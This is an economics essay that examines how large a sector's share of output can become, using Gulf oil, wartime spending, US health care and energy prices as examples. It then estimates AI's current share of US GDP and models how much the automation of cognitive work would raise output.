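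The oil sector can be this large because its customers are all over the world. The six Gulf states pumped 16.1 million barrels of crude a day in 2024 and exported 11.5 million. They produced about a fifth of the world's crude with about 2 percent of the world's GDP, so oil was roughly ten times as large a part of their economies as of the world economy. In general:

sector's share of a country's output ≈ sector's share of world output × (country's share of the sector ÷ country's share of world GDP)

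The term in brackets has a GDP-weighted average of one across all countries, so only countries that together make up a small part of the world economy can have a value of ten.

Gulf oil also costs much less to extract than most other oil but sells at about the same price, so most of its price is value added. Much of that goes to the state. In Kuwait, for example, state-owned companies pump and refine the oil, according to the International Trade Administration's *Kuwait Country Commercial Guide*.

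Oil's share of an exporter's GDP moves with the world oil price. Oil was 29.3 percent of the Gulf states' GDP in 2024 at constant prices, but its share at current prices was lower because oil had become about 18 percent cheaper relative to their total output since the base year. The current-price share also understates these countries' dependence on oil, because their governments spend oil money on construction and salaries that count as non-oil output. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Saudi Arabia would eventually have to tighten their budgets by 6 to 18 percent of non-oil GDP.

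### War economies

A government at war can take resources without waiting for customer demand. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) compares military spending in the six great powers.

| Military spending as a share of national income | 1939 | 1941 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1% | 11% | 42% | 42% |
| United Kingdom | 15% | 53% | 55% | 53% |
| Soviet Union (1937 prices) | – | 28% | 61% | 53% |
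| Germany | 23% | 52% | 70% | – |
| Italy | 8% | 23% | 21% | – |
| Japan | 22% | 27% | 43% | 76% |

The countries define national income slightly differently, so small differences between their shares mean little. Germany's share probably reached about three quarters in 1944, shortly before its economy collapsed.

Governments paid for the war with taxes and borrowing, and used rationing and conscription to move goods and people away from civilian life. How much civilians gave up depended on how fast the economy grew. US GDP rose by more than 70 percent between 1939 and 1944, partly because factories had stood idle before the war, so the output left for non-military purposes was about the same in both years. Britain's GDP grew by only a quarter between 1939 and 1943, and its non-military output fell by about a third.

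Shortages can limit the share of output that even a government with emergency powers devotes to war. In the Second World War, Italy's military spending never rose above 23 percent of output, and Japan's stayed below 45 percent until 1944. Harrison attributes these limits to the loss of imported fuel and materials.

The Soviet case shows that prices affect a sector's share of output even when the state is the buyer. Soviet weapons became cheaper during the war and food became more expensive, so the military's share was far lower at current prices than at prewar prices. If the relative price of everything the military used had halved, a share of 61 percent at prewar prices would have been 44 percent at current prices.

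Wartime shares are also harder to interpret than peacetime ones. An essay from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, objects to treating military jobs like civilian ones, because soldiers received little pay, faced death or injury and had to stay until the war ended. When the state decides both what to buy and what to pay, the share reflects the state's choices, which may differ greatly from what people would have chosen to buy. The shares also fell quickly after the war, and by 1947 US military spending was back below a tenth of GDP.

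### Health care in the United States

US health spending was about 5 percent of GDP in 1960. It reached 18.0 percent in 2024, or $5.3 trillion, according to *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights* from CMS, the federal agency that runs the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. Most of the rise came before 2010, when the share was about 17 percent. It jumped to between 19 and 20 percent in 2020, when the pandemic raised health spending and shrank GDP, and then fell back.

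Rising incomes can explain only part of the growth in health's share. Real GDP per person grew about 3.5-fold between 1960 and 2024. Even at an income elasticity of 1.29, Comin and colleagues' highest estimate for services, that growth would have raised health's share only from 5 to about 7 percent.

Prices could explain most of the rest. Treating patients takes a lot of labour, so cost disease makes care more expensive, and medical prices have more than doubled relative to other consumer prices since 1960. If patients had not cut back, that price rise would have taken the share from 7 to about 17 percent. People cut back on care when they have to pay more for it, but most Americans don't pay the full price of a treatment. Federal, state and local governments financed 47 percent of health spending in 2024 and private businesses another 18 percent, according to the California Health Care Foundation's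 *National Health Spending Almanac* (2026).

The official figures probably overstate the role of prices, as they did for microprocessors and mobile phones. Heart attack patients are much more likely to survive today than in 1960, so part of the recorded price rise probably paid for better care. Demand also appears to have contributed to recent growth. Health spending grew 7.2 percent in 2024 while GDP grew 5.3 percent, and CMS attributes the growth in 2023 and 2024 mainly to people using more care and different kinds of care.

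Incomes and medical costs have risen in other rich countries too, but most of them spend between 9 and 12 percent of GDP on health. The higher American share is therefore due in large part to how the United States pays for care, and isn't a typical result of getting richer.

### Energy during the oil shocks

World oil sales rose from 2 percent of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980, according to the economist David Baqaee's *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (2025). Arab oil producers cut their exports in 1973, and the Iranian Revolution disrupted supply again a few years later.

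The table shows US spending on all kinds of energy over time, using the US Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018). The last row is approximate because it is the change in energy's share divided by the change in energy use per dollar of real GDP.

| United States | 1970 | 1981 | 1998 | 2008 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy spending relative to GDP | 7.7% | 13.3% | 5.8% | 9.6% | 5.6% |
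| Energy use per dollar of real GDP (1970 = 100) | 100 | 80 | 57 | 46 | 41 |
| Relative price of energy (1970 = 100) | 100 | 216 | 131 | 269 | 179 |

Between 1970 and 1981, the price of energy more than doubled relative to other prices, but Americans cut their energy use per dollar of GDP by only a fifth. If the price rise alone caused that cut, the elasticity of substitution (σ) was about 0.3. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, also found very little short-run substitution in US data. Drivers whose cars use a lot of fuel can drive less, but they can't use much less fuel per mile until they buy a new car.

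Over longer periods, people replaced cars, furnaces and factories. Hassler and colleagues estimate that energy-saving technology began improving much faster when the oil shocks hit. Energy use per dollar of GDP kept falling after 1981 even though energy became cheaper again. In 2008 energy was more expensive relative to other prices than in 1981, but spending on it was 9.6 percent of GDP, compared with 13.3 percent in 1981.

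In *The evolution and implications of national energy cost shares*, Agnolucci, De Lipsis and colleagues found a similar pattern in 142 countries between 1980 and 2019. Energy's share of GDP closely followed energy prices in the short run, but in the long run lower energy use offset more than half of the effect of a price rise. The adjustment was slow because buildings and machines last for decades.

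Agnolucci and colleagues also cite a proposal that in developed economies energy's share stays between 5.7 and 8.7 percent of GDP and rebounds when it nears either limit. The US share has gone outside that range, reaching 13.3 percent in 1981 and 4.8 percent in 2020, the lowest figure since EIA's series began in 1970. It came back both times, and was 6.7 percent in 2022, according to EIA's *U.S. energy spending increased by more than 20% in 2022* (2024), and 5.7 percent in 2023, according to EIA's *Alaska residents spent three times more on energy than Florida residents* (2025).

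Economies now seem better able to cope with lost oil. The war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026 caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record, but inflation-adjusted oil prices stayed well below earlier peaks and world growth barely slowed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Crude Calculations*. Emergency stocks and pipelines that bypass the Strait of Hormuz helped, as did lower demand, especially in China, which cut its seaborne crude imports by over 40 percent.

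Baqaee explains why a necessity can have a small share until it becomes scarce. In a competitive economy, a small loss of efficiency among oil producers reduces total output by that loss multiplied by the ratio of oil sales to GDP. A 1 percent loss reduces output by 0.02 percent when oil sales are 2 percent of GDP, and by 0.08 percent when they are 8 percent. The rule works only for small disruptions, because oil's share rises during a large one. Its 2 percent share in 1972 was therefore a poor guide to the damage that shortages would do over the next decade.

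### How the boundaries of a sector affect its ceiling

Services make up roughly four fifths of US output, and their share hasn't clearly peaked. The category includes surgery, haircuts, banking, schools and software, which have little in common except that none is a physical good. Within services, telecommunications' share has shrunk since the 1980s while software's has grown.

The size and date of a peak share depend on how broadly the category is defined, from a single product, which can have a very low peak, to the whole economy, which always has a share of 100 percent. American spending on coal peaked at about 1.1 percent of GDP in 1949, and spending on gasoline peaked at 5.1 percent in 1980, according to *The Shrinking Economic Weight of Energy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Spending on all energy reached 13.3 percent in 1981. Customers switching from coal to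 other fuels lowered coal's share but not energy's.

Businesses in health care and social assistance produce about 8 percent of US GDP, but Americans spend 18 percent of GDP on health. Much of the difference is the value added by drug makers, insurers, public hospitals and other suppliers, which the national accounts count in other sectors.

A single company's sales can also be as large as a whole sector's. An article in EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* notes that Walmart's sales and those of the entire US electricity industry are each about 3 percent of GDP, although losing electricity would do far more harm than losing Walmart.

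For a fair comparison, a category should include products that buyers can easily swap for each other, such as mobile phones and landlines, and exclude the rest. Even a category wide enough to combine utilities, telecommunications, broadcasting and computing produces about 8.5 percent of US GDP, less than manufacturing.

### Could a share grow this large while the price falls?

Scarcity raises a product's share of output only while its price is rising. People barely cut back on energy when it became expensive, and they bought little extra when it became cheap, so energy's share of US GDP fell by more than half between 1981 and 1998. A cheap product can make something else scarce, such as a material it needs, but then the material's share rises instead.

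Rising incomes can outweigh a price decline if the decline is slow. With σ at 0.6 and incomes growing 2 percent a year, a product whose relative price falls 2 percent a year gains share if its income elasticity is above 1.4. If the price falls 20 percent a year, the elasticity must be above 5.5. Health care may be an example of a slow decline. The cost of a given improvement in health has probably fallen for some conditions, but spending has kept growing because doctors can treat more conditions.

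A government can keep a sector's share of output up by buying more as the price falls. If the price halves, it has to buy twice as much to spend the same amount, so it needs a use for the extra. An army may have a use for it during a major war, but few other public programmes could absorb such increases for long.

Exports can raise a sector's share of a country's output even while the product takes a smaller part of world spending, because the country can win customers from its rivals. Suppose a product gets cheaper and falls from 3 to 2 percent of world output, while a country with 2 percent of world GDP increases its share of the market from 10 to 30 percent. The sector then grows from 15 to 30 percent of that country's output, and producers elsewhere shrink. A large economy has much less room to do this. The United States produces about a quarter of world GDP, so even if it supplied the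 whole world with this product, the sector would be only about 8 percent of its output.

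## How large is AI's share of output now?

AI's share of US output was probably below 1 percent in 2025. No official series measures it, and journalists usually quote figures for AI companies' sales or investment, which differ from value added.

| | Amount | Relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2026 | $105 billion | 0.3% |
| Run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, October–November 2026 | $131 billion | 0.4% |
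| Value added by AI in the United States, 2025 | $251 billion | 0.8% |
| Capital spending of five technology firms worldwide, 2026 forecast | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| AI-related investment inside the United States, first quarter of 2026 | about $63 billion in the quarter | 0.8% |

The percentages use Wachter and Wachter's projections of US GDP, which are about $30.5 trillion for 2025 and $31.5 trillion for 2026. The United States produces about a quarter of world GDP, so each percentage would be about a quarter as large if measured against world GDP.

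### Revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest AI developers by revenue, together had run-rate revenue of about $105 billion in August 2026, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an article for the research institute Epoch AI. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The article puts their total at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $6.5 billion a year before that.

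Anthropic kept growing after August, while OpenAI stalled. Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below the company's expectations. The sum of $131 billion is about 0.1 percent of world GDP, or a quarter of what Americans spend on electricity. Smaller developers and companies that build products on the models add to this. You and Bye cite an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the whole market for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) was approaching $200 billion a year in August, or 0.6 percent of US GDP.

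A growing company's run rate is larger than its revenue for the year. Anthropic calculates its run rate by scaling 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions up to a full year. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.2 billion over the first nine months. Even if it earned revenue at October's rate for the whole fourth quarter, its 2026 total would be about $53 billion, a third less than the $81 billion run rate. GDP is also a total for the year, so $53 billion is the better figure to compare with 2026 GDP. The run rate is a better guide to Anthropic's size by the end of the year.

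The calculation also assumes that a month's sales will continue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, according to Deutscher (2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it works out its run rate. According to Landymore (2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*), OpenAI adds income from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage. AI stocks fell in October on a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than people believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

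The two companies also account differently for some sales through partners. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use Anthropic's model, Claude, through a cloud company that keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of expenses. On some sales through partners, OpenAI records only the part it keeps, which here would be $80. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the choice of method depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's figure by 6 to 10 percent. That would reduce the October figure to between $73 billion and $76 billion, and the two companies' total would be about $125 billion.

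Value added is the same under either method, because the cloud company's $20 is either never counted or subtracted as a purchase. How much AI companies buy from others matters more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models) and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That left about $7 billion of its $17 billion in revenue for staff, other suppliers and the owners. But much of the $10 billion went to cloud companies, whose computing services are also part of the AI sector, so we can't calculate the sector's value added from one company's accounts.

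### Value added on an imaginary island

Korinek and McKelvey estimate the whole sector's contribution by imagining that every AI data centre and research lab in the United States is on an island. The workers live on the mainland, where the power stations are. The island's GDP is everything it produces for final use, minus its imports.

The island exports AI services to the mainland. It also trains new models for its own later use, which counts as investment, like a factory building its own machines. Its imports include electricity, labour, chips and buildings. The chips and buildings add as much to its investment as to its imports, so they cancel out.

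AI companies publish too little for anyone to add up these flows directly, so Korinek and McKelvey start from electricity. They convert projections of AI data centres' power use into hours of chip time, based on how much power each type of chip draws, and multiply the hours by each type's hourly rental price. Many companies own their chips, so part of the total is the rent they would otherwise have paid. This gives $219 billion of compute in 2025, up from $90 billion in 2024 and $37 billion in 2023.

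They assume that half of the compute trains models and supports research, and the other half runs models for users (inference). They value training at the cost of its compute. For AI services, they multiply the cost of compute by 1.5 to cover the return on the models and the software around them.

| The island's GDP in 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Training and research | 109.6 |
| AI services (1.5 × 109.6) | 164.4 |
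| Minus electricity | –11.9 |
| Minus labour for AI services | –11.0 |
| Minus data-centre labour | –0.4 |
| Total | 250.7 |

Treating labour as an import makes the island's GDP smaller than ordinary value added, which includes pay. Adding the pay back gives $262 billion, or about 0.9 percent of US GDP. That total still leaves out the pay of researchers who build the models.

The even split between training and use comes from anecdotal evidence, but changing it has only a modest effect on the total. By the same arithmetic, the island's GDP would be $229 billion if a quarter of compute served users and $273 billion if three quarters did. The markup matters more, since the total would be $196 billion without one and $305 billion with a markup of 2. Korinek and McKelvey chose 1.5 from data on AI companies' gross margins, which they say are hard to observe.

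The cost of compute makes up nearly all of the estimate. Korinek and McKelvey use the lowest contract price for each type of chip and hold it constant over time. They checked the result against chip sales data, and the two methods agreed once they accounted for the sales data being worldwide.

A bigger problem is that customers didn't pay $164 billion for AI services in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had a run rate of $30 billion at the end of that year, so they must have earned less than that over the year. The whole generative AI market reached a run rate of only about $175 billion by June 2026. Unless the estimate is too high, most of the $164 billion must therefore represent AI that nobody paid for directly, such as free chatbots and probably the AI inside search engines and social media.

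Korinek and McKelvey deliberately include free services, which revenue figures miss. Official statistics include only the advertising or other sales that these services bring in, so 0.8 percent is probably a high estimate for 2025. The 2026 share is likely to be much larger, because spending on compute more than doubled in each of the previous two years.

### Investment

Most of the money going into AI pays for data centres and the chips inside them. Wachter and Wachter put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Alphabet (which owns Google) at $381 billion in 2025, or 1.2 percent of US GDP, and expected it to be $755 billion in 2026, or 2.4 percent.

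That forecast now looks slightly low. By late October, the four companies other than Oracle expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. With Wachter and Wachter's $65 billion for Oracle, the five companies' total for 2026 is about 2.5 percent of US GDP.

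Epoch AI's estimate is much lower. Investment in AI data centres, computers and networking equipment inside the United States was about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026 (Juniewicz 2026, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*). Investment in all computing infrastructure was about 1.5 percent, up from an average of 0.7 percent between 2015 and 2022.

Epoch AI based most of its estimate on official statistics. It extended the 2015–2022 trend in spending on computers as a share of GDP and attributed any spending above the trend to AI. It then added spending on data-centre construction and its own estimate of spending on networking equipment.

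The five companies' spending in the same quarter was about $150 billion, or about 2 percent of US output, according to Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*. Epoch AI's 0.8 percent is only about $63 billion. Two differences explain most of the gap:

- The companies report spending all over the world. Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of big cloud companies' capital spending is in the United States, and applying that share reduces $150 billion to $105 billion.
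- Their capital spending also pays for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services. Wachter and Wachter use 2022 as the year before the AI boom, when the five spent $155 billion. Subtracting the American part of that, about $27 billion a quarter, leaves $78 billion.

The remaining $15 billion might be land, leases or payments for equipment that has not yet arrived. Epoch AI's method could also miss some AI spending if companies are buying fewer computers for other purposes. But its figure covers every company, including AI cloud firms outside the five, such as CoreWeave, so the gap for the five alone is larger than $15 billion. Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, puts AI investment in 2026 between these estimates, at 1.8 percent of US GDP, and at 0.9 percent of GDP worldwide.

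Even the lower figure overstates how much this investment adds to US output now, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. Epoch AI found that growth in computer spending closely follows net imports of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. If a company imports a $30,000 chip, investment and imports both rise by $30,000 and GDP doesn't change. The chip adds to GDP only once it is running and earning money, and its earnings depend partly on the price of AI services.

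### How fast AI gets cheaper

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls by more than 90 percent a year. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where many companies sell access to their models. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of text roughly a word long. Korinek and McKelvey sorted the models into tiers by benchmark performance and tracked the cheapest token price in each tier. Within tiers, that price fell about 97 percent a year, or 35-fold. But the models' answers also grew about 2.2-fold in length each year, so the price of a task fell 16-fold, or 94 percent.

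Epoch AI used a different method and got a similar result. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by a factor of 13, or 92 percent, each year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

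The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66 percent a quarter at first and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up. The rate also varies by task, from 7-fold a year for some games to 19-fold for some mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range more widely, from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

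Some of the decline could come from companies selling below cost to attract customers. Korinek and McKelvey cite evidence that AI companies earn a modest gross margin on running their models, which suggests that such subsidies aren't the main cause. A more serious limitation is that the price of a benchmark answer is only part of the cost of finished work. A company that uses AI to write contracts also pays for failed attempts and for a lawyer to check the result, and those costs probably fall much more slowly.

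Hardware may also slow the decline. The Federal Reserve (2026) says high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, is becoming a bottleneck as models grow, and Korinek and McKelvey note that compute has been getting more expensive.

### Why volume grows so much faster than spending

Korinek and McKelvey report that spending on AI compute grew by over 140 percent a year and quality-adjusted output by over 2,000 percent. Both rates can be right, because volume growth equals spending growth divided by the change in price. Each number in the table is the 2025 value as a multiple of the 2024 value.

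| | Spending | Price | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running models for users | 2.4 | 0.06 | 39 |
| Training models | 2.4 | 0.27 | 9 |
| Both | 2.4 | 0.10 | 24 |

For running models, 2.4 divided by 0.06 is about 39. Training got cheaper more slowly because Korinek and McKelvey count only two sources of improvement. Newer chips did more work for the same money, and better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given quality by about two thirds. Running models and training each account for half of spending, so the combined volume figure is the average of 39 for running and 9 for training. That is a 24-fold increase, or growth of about 2,300 percent.

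Buyers mostly don't experience a 94 percent price cut, because they move to better models. A software company that spends $1,000 a month on the best coding model might spend the same on its successor a year later, but the accounts would show a large rise in volume if statisticians adjusted fully for quality.

The volume estimate depends heavily on how statisticians measure quality. If the quality-adjusted price of running models had fallen by 75 percent instead of 94 percent, volume would have grown about 10-fold instead of 39-fold.

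Constant-price shares can also be badly misleading for AI, because its prices have collapsed. Korinek and McKelvey's island produced $251 billion in 2025 at current prices, but $31 trillion at 2023 prices, which is more than the whole US economy produced in 2023. They calculate that if all the quality gains had passed into the rest of the economy's output, US growth in 2025 would have been at most 4 percentage points higher than the official figures.

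## Would automating cognitive work meet the same limits?

Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for cognitive work, meaning work that a person could do remotely with a computer. Cognitive work would then take about a third of US output, compared with about 2 percent for software. In their model, if AI did all of this work, the AI sector would keep very little of that third, because the work would become cheap and its share of output would shrink, as happened to computer hardware.

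### Tasks as complements

The model treats production as a list of necessary tasks, which economists call weak links. Michael Kremer proposed an early version in 1993, partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The shuttle exploded because one kind of rubber seal, the O-ring, became brittle in the cold.

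In this model, σ measures how easily a business can make up for less of one task by doing more of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, so tasks are strong complements. For example, a restaurant that can take unlimited bookings still serves only as many meals as its kitchen can cook.

Within a single task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and a business uses whichever costs less. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes ten invoices an hour, or $3 each. A machine that rents for $6 an hour and processes one invoice an hour is too expensive. If the machine can process two an hour, it also costs $3 per invoice, so the business can switch but saves nothing at first. It saves money as the machine gets faster while the clerk's speed stays the same. At 20 invoices an hour, the machine costs 30 cents per invoice.

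### Unlimited cognitive work

How much would output grow if machines did some tasks with infinite productivity? Let A be the amount of work done on those tasks, R the amount done on the rest, and Y total output. The model combines them as follows, where a and b are fixed weights and k = (1 − σ) ÷ σ:

1 ÷ Y^k = a ÷ A^k + b ÷ R^k

In competitive markets, the automated tasks earn a share of income s = a × (Y ÷ A)^k, and the rest earn 1 − s = b × (Y ÷ R)^k. If σ is below one, k is positive, so a ÷ A^k falls to zero when A grows without limit. Only b ÷ R^k remains, and it equals (1 − s) ÷ Y^k, with Y at its old level. Therefore:

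new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| Gain in GDP from infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 0.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| Cognitive work (s = one third) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti report an 18 percent gain from automating cognitive work at a σ of 0.3, but their formula gives 19 percent. Jones also tells audiences that infinite software would make them 2 percent richer, a figure that assumes a σ of 0.5. At the paper's σ of 0.3, the gain is under 1 percent.

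These figures follow the March 2026 version of the paper, and the model's σ also seems to have changed since then. Bayesian Investor's July 2026 blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, gives σ as 0.2, which would cut the gain from unlimited cognitive work to 11 percent. Conversable Economist reports that in Jones's published essay, replacing half of all inputs raises GDP by 19 percent, which also fits a σ of 0.2.

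Even automating nearly all work has a limited effect on output when σ is low. If machines did 95 percent of the work, measured by cost, with infinite productivity, output would rise 3.6-fold at a σ of 0.3 and 8,000-fold at a σ of 0.75.

The formula holds the output of the other tasks fixed, so the people who used to do cognitive work add nothing elsewhere. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48 percent instead of 19, with the same machines and a σ of 0.3. Many of them would be worse at the new work, at least at first, so 48 percent is probably too high, but 19 percent is too low if displaced workers find other jobs.

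### The shrinking share of automated tasks

As A grows, output rises but the automated tasks' share of income, a × (Y ÷ A)^k, falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the tasks that remain scarce. The table shows how quickly a one-third share shrinks as cognitive work gets cheaper relative to other work.

| Price of cognitive work, relative to other tasks | Share at σ = 0.3 | Share at σ = 0.5 | Share at σ = 0.75 |
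|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 times cheaper | 9% | 14% | 22% |
| 100 times cheaper | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| 1,000 times cheaper | 0.4% | 1.6% | 8% |

So AI would earn the most from cognitive work when it first became as cheap as people. Suppose it took over all of that work at that point, and its price then fell 94 percent a year, as Korinek and McKelvey estimate for a fixed level of AI performance. With σ at 0.3, its share of output would drop from 33 percent to 6.5 percent after one year and 1 percent after two. Actual changes would be much slower, because businesses adopt AI one task at a time and the cost of finished work falls more slowly than the cost of a benchmark answer.

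The income moves to the tasks that people still do. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones's explanation is that they do much more than read scans. Another economist, Benjamin Jones, also argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that bottlenecks and falling prices could make automation good for workers.

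Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978 and Baqaee applied to oil, also explains why the gains run out. Because cognitive work has a one-third share, a 1 percent improvement in it adds 0.33 percent to output. At a σ of 0.3, that share falls to 9 percent once the economy uses twice as much cognitive work, so the next 1 percent improvement adds only 0.09 percent. Adding up these small steps, with the output of other tasks held fixed, gives exactly the weak-links formula.

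Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's cost disease to AI in 2019 and concluded that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve." Their model assumed that machines' productivity at each task stayed constant while the number of automated tasks grew. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti let the machines improve as well.

### What happens to capital's share

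The two effects that shape computers' share of income also shape the share that goes to capital as a whole. That share rises when capital takes over new tasks, because the pay for those tasks then goes to capital instead of labour. It falls when capital gets better at the tasks it already does, as long as σ is below one. Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, call this a "tug of war".

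In US private business, the two effects have nearly cancelled each other out. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent. Most of that rise came after 2000.

The theory does not guarantee such a balance. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia model machines that improve by collecting data from their work. When tasks are complements in their model, automation spreads to new tasks fast enough to outweigh the falling cost of those already automated, so capital's share grows. AI's share of output would depend on the same two forces. A fixed set of AI tasks loses share as it gets cheaper, so the sector grows relative to GDP only if AI keeps taking on new work that is still expensive.

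### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to explain US productivity growth, meaning growth in output beyond what extra workers and capital account for. To find out which tasks machines did in each decade, they asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and label how far businesses had automated each one. On average, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks in private business each year.

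They also assume that the tasks businesses automate at any time use at least as much labour as the average task that people still do. The reasoning is that work people find hard, such as solving equations, tends to be easy for machines, while walking or recognising objects is the reverse. From these inputs they estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Their accounting then splits productivity growth as follows:

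productivity growth = baseline growth + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

For private business between 1950 and 2023, this is roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6. Nearly all the growth came from using machines that improved faster than people.

Jones and Tonetti measure automation's contribution by supposing that businesses stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the same rate. The machines' old tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share fell to almost zero, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. At least 1.0 of the 1.2 points of yearly productivity growth would have disappeared, or 87 percent before rounding. Stopping new automation in agriculture in 1950 removes 28 percent of growth there. Stopping it in 1987 removes 20 percent of later growth in computer manufacturing, 50 percent in software and retail, and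 57 percent in motor vehicles.

The 87 percent figure assumes that inventors would have kept improving machines just as fast with no new tasks to use them for. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would probably have shifted. Their results also changed considerably between versions. In January 2026, they found that essentially all the growth would have vanished, and that machines had improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people. Balsinde's summary of their February talk, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

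The calculation suggests that AI will add little to growth if it only gets better at what computers already do.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model for their forecasts. Businesses spend part of their output on research, which yields ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They run the model from 2020 in two versions. In one, machines improve at the rate seen across private business, and in the other, all machines improve as fast as those in computer manufacturing, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do.

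| | March 2026 paper | Jones's slides, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Past patterns continue: income per person in 2060, compared with steady growth | 13% higher | 15% higher |
| Past patterns continue: growth in 2075 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| All machines improve like computers: growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| All machines improve like computers: growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |

If past patterns continue, whether machines eventually do every task hardly matters for the next 75 years. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth later slows to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve, and capital's share falls to zero. In the computer version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. That version starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the long-run US rate, so its dates are best read as illustrative.

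The difference between the two versions comes from the strength of the feedback from ideas to automation and back. Jones and Tonetti approximate it like this:

strength = (yearly human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ output growth

If the result is above 1, growth eventually explodes. For private business it is (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or just under 1, so the slow version is close to the dividing line. For computers, whose automation rate is about 4 percent a year, it is about 2. By the same approximation, raising σ to 0.5 would increase the private business figure to 1.3, and halving the automation rate would cut it to about 0.6. Small errors in σ or the automation rate can therefore change whether growth is forecast to explode in the long run, although they matter much less for the next few decades.

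### Is σ between tasks below one?

Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti rely mainly on estimates of how readily businesses substitute capital for labour. They cite a review of many studies with an estimate of 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These should be upper limits for σ. When wages rise, a business can do relatively more of the tasks that machines already handle, or it can give machines some of the workers' tasks. The estimates include both responses, but σ covers only the first.

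Even with an upper limit of 0.7, the possible gains in output vary widely. Unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 158 percent at 0.7, about eight times the increase at 0.3.

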